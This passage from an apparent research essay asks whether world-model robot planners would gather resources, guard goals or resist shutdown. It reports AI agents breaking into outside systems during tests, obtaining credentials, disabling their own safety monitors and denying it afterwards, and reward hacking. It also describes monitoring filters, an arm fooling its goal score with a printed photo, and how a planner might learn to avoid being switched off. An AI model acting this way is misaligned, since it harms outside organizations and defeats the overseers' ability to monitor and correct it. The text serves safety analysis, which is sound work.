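If a print of the goal photograph is lying on the table, an arm might also be able to lower its embedding distance by holding the print up to the camera. This requires no power over anything outside the room, and it might work best when the real goal is infeasible.

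### Agents that can run any command

Language-model agents are the most capable systems with wide action spaces. Many can write and run programs, browse the web and use other people's services. They follow written instructions and don't choose actions by minimizing an explicit distance to a goal.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into outside organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of text from a fictional target. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. In BoMAI's terms, the room wasn't sealed, so actions in the outside world could help with the task.

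Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless in narrowly pursuing their tasks and had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real. It found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to evade oversight. One model stopped when it realized that the systems were real, though it usually carried on when Anthropic reran parts of the episode.

In the most serious case, the model gathered resources in the way the classic argument predicts. It needed an account with an online service, so it looked for money to pay for a phone number, then found a way to register without one. It later obtained login details that gave it access to a company's database. Each step made new actions available, as resources do in the formal model.

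Another model broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task. The agent in the formal model, by contrast, can always halt without using any resources. A system that cannot give up, or a planner with no stopping rule, has one fewer harmless option.

Anthropic later built simulated versions of the test in which the only solution lay outside the permitted scope, which is close to giving the model an infeasible goal. The model from the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5, took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Two newer models did so in 31% and 33%. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke such behavior, and in every harmful run the model described the situation as fake in some way. The results also don't show how much the lack of a permitted solution contributed, because there was no comparison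 with solvable versions.

The incidents also show that a wide action space is much harder to limit. A cap on hand movements needs only arithmetic, but a filter on commands has to determine what each command is for. Anthropic tested a filter that reviews each proposed action before the agent carries it out. It would have blocked 66% of the actions taken by the model in the most serious case, 55% of those taken by a second model and only 7% of those taken by a third. In limited reruns, Mythos 5 often responded to a block by trying something similar.

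OpenAI reported milder cases in October 2026, in which two of its agents weakened safety monitoring during internal coding jobs. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that one agent, which had been told not to send messages on a workplace chat app, switched off security alerts while fixing a testing system. The other removed its monitor while copying code from another project. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) adds that one of the agents later denied weakening the monitoring.

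OpenAI had not determined whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or tended to evade monitoring. The first explanation would fit the company's July warning, in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), that persistence gives long-running models more opportunities to take unwanted actions. After one such model failed in new ways during internal use, OpenAI paused access to it and added monitoring of whole runs. Such monitoring could also catch a robot arm that drags its base across the floor a millimetre at a time.

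### Is an unlimited horizon necessary?

The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, and the objective was a single piece of text. A machine can evidently take extreme measures without an unlimited horizon or an objective that always rewards more. A finite horizon therefore doesn't guarantee safety when a capable agent can do a great deal within it.

However, an agent that keeps replanning can work for 34 hours without planning 34 hours ahead. We can't tell from the incidents how far ahead the models were planning, so we also can't tell from them how short a planning horizon would have prevented the harm.

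Some of the behavior may also come from habits learned in training. Anthropic suspects that reward hacking in flawed training environments explains much of the difference in how readily its models crossed boundaries. In a simplified re-creation of an attack by OpenAI's agents, none of eight production models carried out the attack, but a variant that Anthropic had deliberately trained in environments that encouraged reward hacking did so in 38% of runs. A basic embedding-distance planner has no such habits, although PiJEPA could inherit some from the network that proposes its movements.

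This makes the incidents weak evidence about embedding-distance planners. Compared with V-JEPA 2-AC, the language models had more actions to choose from, much more time and far more knowledge of how accounts, passwords and companies work, and they did not score their options by distance. Giving V-JEPA 2-AC a keyboard would remove only the first of these differences, and the planner would still need a world model that could predict what a password can be used for.

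## What the world model can foresee

A plan influences what a robot does only if the world model predicts that the plan lowers the distance and the search happens to try it. These two conditions are the fifth and sixth premises of the argument for drastic action. A planner's predictions depend on its training recordings, and its search tries a few thousand candidate plans.

### What a drastic plan requires the model to know

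Gathering resources or resisting shutdown scores well only if the model predicts a whole chain of events. If the model misses one event, the plan looks useless.

| Action | What the model must predict | What Droid's recordings contain |
|---|---|---|
| Fetching a tool | Holding the tool lets the arm produce scenes it otherwise couldn't | The arm grasping and moving objects |
| Gathering money or computing power | The resource can later be turned into progress toward the photograph | Nothing relevant from an arm on a desk |
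| Blocking an off switch | A person is about to press it, later commands will then fail, and blocking prevents this | Very little, since the operator should be out of view |
| Guarding the goal photograph | Later searches would pursue a different photograph | Nothing, since a person steered the arm |

Assran and colleagues trained V-JEPA 2-AC on the Droid dataset. *DROID* (Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues, 2024) describes how 50 people at 13 institutions recorded about 76,000 successful episodes in a year, plus roughly 16,000 failures. The protocol listed "teleoperator in camera view" among the common mistakes to prevent, so a model trained on these recordings has few chances to learn what a person near the robot is about to do. The software occasionally prompted collectors to nudge the robot's base or add and remove objects, but because people made those changes, the model doesn't learn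 from them that the arm could make them itself.

Assran and colleagues used about 23,000 of the recordings, cut into four-second clips. If the benefit of fetching something comes ten seconds later, no clip shows both the fetching and the benefit.

Other teams have removed more. Inspectors for *RoboMIND* (2024), another robot dataset, filtered out failures such as a gripper opening too early and dropping a carrot, though the team released 5,000 of them separately. *MolmoAct2* (2026) kept only successful Droid episodes and cut out significant pauses, leaving 74,604 episodes. An interrupted robot would probably appear in such data as a failure or a pause. Teams remove this data to improve performance, but a team that wanted its robot to cope with interruptions would have reason to put it back.

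A network can predict some things that no recording shows, such as how an unfamiliar mug will move when the gripper pushes it. Predicting that a hand on a switch will make every later command fail requires generalizing much further from the recordings, in which commands almost always work.

### Whether the search would find the plan

The planner can't choose a plan that its search never tries, even if the world model would predict the outcome correctly. In the corridor with the key and the locked door, only one plan gets a robot with a horizon of 11 through the door: three steps left, then eight steps right. With three moves available at each step, there are about 177,000 plans of that length. LeWorldModel tries 9,000 candidates at its most thorough setting, and a search that drew that many at random would find the right plan about 5% of the time. The cross-entropy method would probably do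 worse because it tends to abandon detours early.

He and colleagues cite an analysis in which a limited search fails at long horizons even with a perfect world model. Learned proposals make good plans easier to find, but mostly plans like those in the recordings. So for now, premise 6 fails for most long or unusual plans, even ones that would score well.

### A single predicted future

The usual world model in these planners predicts one next embedding for each action. *VJEPA* (2026), which proposes a probabilistic alternative, describes the training objective as a deterministic prediction loss. When an action could have several outcomes, that loss determines which single embedding the model learns to predict.

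Suppose a push leaves a cup standing 70% of the time and knocks it off the table 30% of the time. One number in the embedding is 0 if the cup is standing and 10 if it has fallen. A model trained on squared error, like LeWorldModel, does best by predicting the mean, which is 3 and matches neither outcome. If the goal photograph shows the cup standing, that prediction adds $3^2=9$ to the squared distance, although the two possible outcomes would add 30 on average. A model trained on absolute error, like V-JEPA 2-AC, does best by predicting the median, which is 0. It would predict that the cup stays up, and the risk of a fall would not affect the score until a fall became more likely than not.

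An embedding-distance planner does not estimate its probability of success, so it would not keep acting to become more certain, as Bostrom's paperclip agent would. Once the predicted scene matches the goal photograph, looking again from another angle uses up steps without improving the match.

For a related reason, such a planner assigns no value to gathering information. Each plan is a fixed sequence of actions with one predicted result, so nothing the robot observes along the way can change the rest of it.

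Other learned models do output a probability of success. The world model in *ICPRL* (2026), a system for solving physical puzzles, outputs one for each proposed action, and the planner uses it directly. A second score averages this probability over slightly altered versions of the action. Bostrom's argument could apply to a planner like this if its actions included further checks or ways to gather resources.

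### Ice, locked doors and averaged predictions

A planner that cannot represent risk has no reason to gather resources to guard against it, but it also has no reason to be careful. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (November 2026) tests how much harm this causes. It uses LeWorldModel's networks and measures time in chunks of five actions.

In its ice example, the direct path to the goal takes 10 chunks. Halfway along, the agent falls through the ice with a probability of one half and is stuck until the episode ends at 50 chunks. The expected time is

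$$0.5\times10+0.5\times50=30$$

A detour around the ice always takes 20. Crossing would be better only if the chance of falling were below 25%. The standard planner crosses anyway, because its averaged prediction doesn't show the fall. Scoring by distance adds a second error, since a fallen agent five chunks from the goal can score better than a safe one partway along the detour.

The paper proves that no amount of searching can fix the first error. In one possible world, the first step of the crossing always leads to a harmless state whose embedding happens to lie halfway between "safe" and "fallen". In another, the same step leads to "safe" or "fallen" at random. The average prediction is the same in both worlds, so a planner that uses only the average acts the same way in both and must choose badly in at least one. With the numbers from the ice example, its expected losses in the two worlds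 add up to at least 10 chunks. In an experiment, giving a single-prediction planner 20 to 22 times as many candidates raised success by 10 percentage points on one task and hardly changed it on three others.

In the paper's locked-door example, checking the switch first shortens the average trip from 14 chunks to 12, but a planner with one fixed sequence counts that check as two wasted chunks.

### Contingent Latent Planning

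The paper's own planner, Contingent Latent Planning, keeps the world model unchanged and makes three changes to how plans are scored.

A small network adds random variation to each prediction, so the same plan produces eight possible futures, some of which may include a fall. The researchers trained this network on 5,000 episodes that the world model had never seen, because the world model's errors on its own training episodes are too small to show how much outcomes vary.

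Second, an estimate of the time to the goal replaces embedding distance. Training keeps this estimate at about one chunk or less between neighboring frames and pushes it up between random ones. Since no recorded agent climbs out of the hole in the ice, training doesn't hold down the estimate from there to the goal, and it rises toward a cap of 50 chunks. The method learns that a fall is irreversible without anyone labeling it a failure. An estimate that had to be the same in both directions couldn't do this, because falling in takes only one chunk.

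Third, each candidate contains a main plan and an alternative. After one or two chunks, the planner sorts the eight futures into two groups by how they would look to the agent. Each group then continues with whichever plan suits it better. The agent replans before it would switch, so it never directly executes the alternative. Including the alternative gives the main plan credit for a step that reveals useful information.

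The researchers tested the planner on nine simulated tasks, with 200 episodes each.

| Task | What can go wrong | Standard planner | Contingent Latent Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rooms, ice patch | The agent falls through | 75% | 99.5% |
| Two rooms, one cracked floor | The agent falls through | 39% | 83.5% |
| Two rooms, random pushes | Nothing irreversible | 93.5% | 100% |
| Two rooms, locked door | The agent tries the wrong door | 0% | 71% |
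| Arm, narrow hazard | The arm breaks | 60.5% | 92% |
| Arm, wide hazard | The arm breaks | 57% | 90.5% |
| Pushing a block near a pit | The block falls in | 37.5% | 13.5% |
| Pushing a block near a pit | The pusher falls in | 46% | 50.5% |
| Carrying a cube near a hole | The cube falls in | 0% | 0.5% |
| Average | | 45.4% | 66.8% |

The researchers switched the hazards off to separate accidents from other failures. A planner with one predicted future and the new time estimate then solved at least 99.5% of episodes in both ice-and-floor tasks and both arm tasks. With the hazards on, the same planner fell through the ice in 22.5% of episodes and through the cracked floor in 42.5%, and it broke the arm on the narrow hazard in 32.5%. So nearly all of its failures on these tasks were irreversible accidents.

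In each of these accidents, the agent took a short route to a goal it could have reached safely, and the accident left it unable to reach that goal. None of them involved a resource or any preparation. A search can also cause harm without any strategy by picking plans that score well only because of prediction errors, as Pham and Bera warn.

Predicting the fall was not enough to prevent it. Sampling eight futures raised success by only 6.5 points on average across the four tasks when the score was the standard distance, but by 20 to 22 points on each task when the score was the time estimate. Branching added only 1 to 4 points, because a fall comes without warning and no observation would have helped.

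The new planner did worst at manipulating objects, where controllers that learned actions directly from the recordings did best. In the cube task, the embedding barely changes when the cube moves, so the planner drops the cube and matches the arm's pose. In the first pit task, the safe route first takes the pusher away from its position in the goal photograph, and a planner that looks five chunks ahead rarely completes it. The standard planner pushes straight across and succeeds more often. A short horizon can therefore rule out a careful detour as well as a trip to fetch a key.

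### How the remedies bring back the drive for certainty

A planner that averages a plan's score over sampled futures gets something close to the plan's probability of success. A plan that fails in one of eight futures scores worse than one that avoids that failure, so it can be worth spending time to find out which future is coming. In a test on the locked-door task, the true simulator and the true time to the goal replaced the learned ones. The planner visited the switch in 73.5% of episodes and succeeded in 87% with branching, but never visited the switch and succeeded in 59% without it.

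Checking the switch is a small preparatory action, since it takes two chunks and helps only later. But the incentive is much weaker than in Bostrom's example, where inspections use up nothing the agent values, because this planner counts every chunk. In the ice example, failure takes 40 chunks longer than success, so a two-chunk check that removed the risk would be worthwhile only if the risk were above 5%. The planner would usually miss smaller risks anyway, because an outcome with a 1% chance appears in only about 8% of batches of eight futures.

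The same training might also lead a planner to avoid being shut down, which is more troubling. In the hazard tasks, the agent or object freezes after an accident and turns dark in the image. A camera might record something similar when someone switches a robot off. If the recordings included shutdowns but no restarts, training would place being switched off as far from the goal as falling through the ice, again without any label. Sampled futures might include a shutdown whenever a person stood near the switch, and the planner would then favor movements that made it less likely. Nobody has tested this. Recordings that continued through a restart would weaken the effect by showing a way back from "off" to the goal.

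Another remedy for a world model's ignorance, with nearly the opposite effect, is to penalize plans whose predicted scenes look unlike the training data. Jing and Boularias (2025) test this in *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, where they write that in practice world models always have gaps in their knowledge. Their planner measures how unfamiliar a scene is by how poorly a second network reproduces its embedding. In simulated tests with small training sets, the penalty reduced the final error from 1.39 to 1.01 for arranging a rope and from 9.2 to 5.4 for a cloth, averaged over only five scenes each.

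Jing and Boularias consider the resulting bias against unseen states a limitation. It is partly an advantage for the safety argument, since a scheme to gather resources would probably lead to scenes unlike any in the recordings. But the planner weighs the penalty against distance to the goal, so enough predicted progress could outweigh it. The penalty also gives little protection against accidents that the recordings contain, such as a fall through ice.

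### How accuracy and horizon depend on each other

A planner needs both foresight and competence to choose a preparatory action. Prediction errors compound, so looking further ahead requires more accuracy at each step. A model that predicts each step correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, would predict all 11 steps of the trip for the key correctly 57% of the time. At 99% per step, it would do so 90% of the time.

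Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, analyzed what happens when an agent estimates a model from data and then plans as if the model were exact. The agent's results count with a discount rate $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$, but it may plan with a lower rate $\gamma$, which amounts to a shorter horizon. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the value it loses compared with perfect planning is at most

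$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)}R_{\max}+\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2|S||A||\Pi_\gamma|}{\delta}}$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, $n$ is the number of observations of each action in each state, and $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. $|\Pi_\gamma|$ is the number of policies, or complete rules of behavior, that are optimal under some model of the world. The first term is the loss from ignoring distant rewards, which disappears when $\gamma=\gamma_{\text{eval}}$. The second is the loss from planning with an inexact model, which grows with the horizon and shrinks with more data.

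The second term grows partly because more policies could be the best when the horizon is longer. At $\gamma=0$ there is normally only one, which takes the highest immediate reward in each state. Near $\gamma=1$, a large share of all policies could be the best, so chance errors in the model can mislead the planner in more ways. Jiang and colleagues also tested this in small random worlds with ten states. The best planning horizon could be shorter than the one used to judge the results, and it tended to lengthen as the agent had more data.

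Short horizons can also work better when an agent sees only part of its world. In *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, Lefebvre and Durand (2025) took 10,000 random worlds of ten states and merged some states so that the agent couldn't tell them apart. The fewer states it could distinguish, the less it lost by planning only a short way ahead. When it could distinguish none, looking one step ahead was enough. In a pole-balancing task, the longest horizon worked best with perfect sensors, but a shorter one could do better with moderate noise. A robot with one camera also sees only part of its world. However, both papers study rewards and discounting, so for planners that use a distance score and a cutoff, they support only the general pattern.

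In experiments with learned world models, longer horizons also help only up to a point. *HaM-World* (2026) varied the horizon of a reward-maximizing planner in four simulated control tasks. The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps. At 20 steps, the reward on three of the tasks was 9 to 86% lower than at 6 steps, the planner's usual horizon. In *UniJEPA* (2026), lengthening the horizon from two steps to five raised planning success from 68.4% to 75.8%, while ten steps added little and halved the speed.

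Improving the model makes longer horizons more usable, but so far only to a degree. *JointGV* (2026) corrected the predictions of DINO-WM, an embedding-distance planner built on a pretrained image encoder. At twice DINO-WM's usual horizon, success on a block-pushing task rose from 5 in 50 to 8 or 9 in 50. At five times the usual horizon, planning still failed, although the final positions were closer to the goal. In *Beyond a single latent space* (2026), training a model on chains of five predictions instead of one raised success on distant goals from 32% to 69%, but with chains of ten, success was only 37%.

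Lower prediction error does not always mean better planning. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three versions of LeWorldModel and found that the one with the lowest one-step error was the worst at reaching distant goals. One possible reason is that sharper predictions led the search to choose near-maximal movements, which a score based only on the end of the plan doesn't penalize. The versions also differed in how many past frames they used, so the cause remains unclear.

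Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ATM*, suggest a better measure of competence. They trained a small network to identify which action caused a real change between two embeddings. The network's accuracy tracked planning success much better than prediction error did. They also tested whether the same network could identify actions from the world model's predicted changes. Some models predicted a distinctive effect for each action that did not match its real effect.

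This kind of competence would matter most for a drastic plan, which depends on knowing what a particular action leads to. The experiments with an exact simulator and a much larger predictor showed that it does not by itself make the planner look further ahead. But a better model gives developers a reason to extend the horizon, so premises 3 and 5 may become true of these planners at about the same time.

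### Whether more video would supply the missing knowledge

V-JEPA 2 learned from far more internet video than robot video, which the survey *World Models* (2026) presents as a strength of the method. Internet video shows people charging batteries, paying for things and switching machines off. A world model could therefore get some of the knowledge that drastic plans require from video that researchers already use.

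Assran and colleagues write that the pretrained model's predictions "do not directly take into account the causal effect of actions". Only the robot recordings connect those predictions to the robot's own actions. The pretraining clips were also short, lasting at most 16 seconds, and trials with clips two and four times as long brought no further improvement on the researchers' tests of video understanding. No single clip would show a person buying a tool and then using it the next day.

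More video alone did not produce a better planner in the one comparison Assran and colleagues ran. They adapted Cosmos, a video-generating model trained on 20 million hours of video, to the Droid recordings and used it to control the same kind of arm. Cosmos reached positions in 80% of trials but never completed a pick-and-place task, while V-JEPA 2-AC completed such tasks in 80% of trials with a cup and 50% with a box. The comparison is weak evidence about the value of video, because Cosmos was so slow that it could try only a tenth as many candidates and still took four minutes per movement.

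Video helps a model anticipate people. When V-JEPA 2 predicted what a person in a cooking video would do one second later, the right action was among its five best guesses 39.7% of the time, averaged over types of action, compared with 27.6% for the previous best system. Larger encoders did better, and accuracy fell for predictions further ahead. RoboJEPA's planner also predicts about one second ahead, so a future planner might foresee a hand reaching for its off switch in time to react. V-JEPA 2-AC can't use this ability directly, because it replaces the video predictor with one trained on Droid, where people are rarely in view.

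Broader video is more likely to teach a model that someone is about to press a switch than that its own commands will then stop working, or that getting in the way would prevent this. To learn the last two, the model would need recordings of people interrupting robots, with the robots' commands included. Companies that put robots in homes and warehouses will probably collect such recordings for ordinary reasons, such as teaching the robots to work safely around people.

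A planner is more likely to get knowledge about money, passwords and institutions from a language model, which already has a great deal of it, than from video. Assran and colleagues propose connecting world models to language models so that people can state goals in words. If the language model also proposed subgoals or predicted the results of actions, the planner could use that knowledge.
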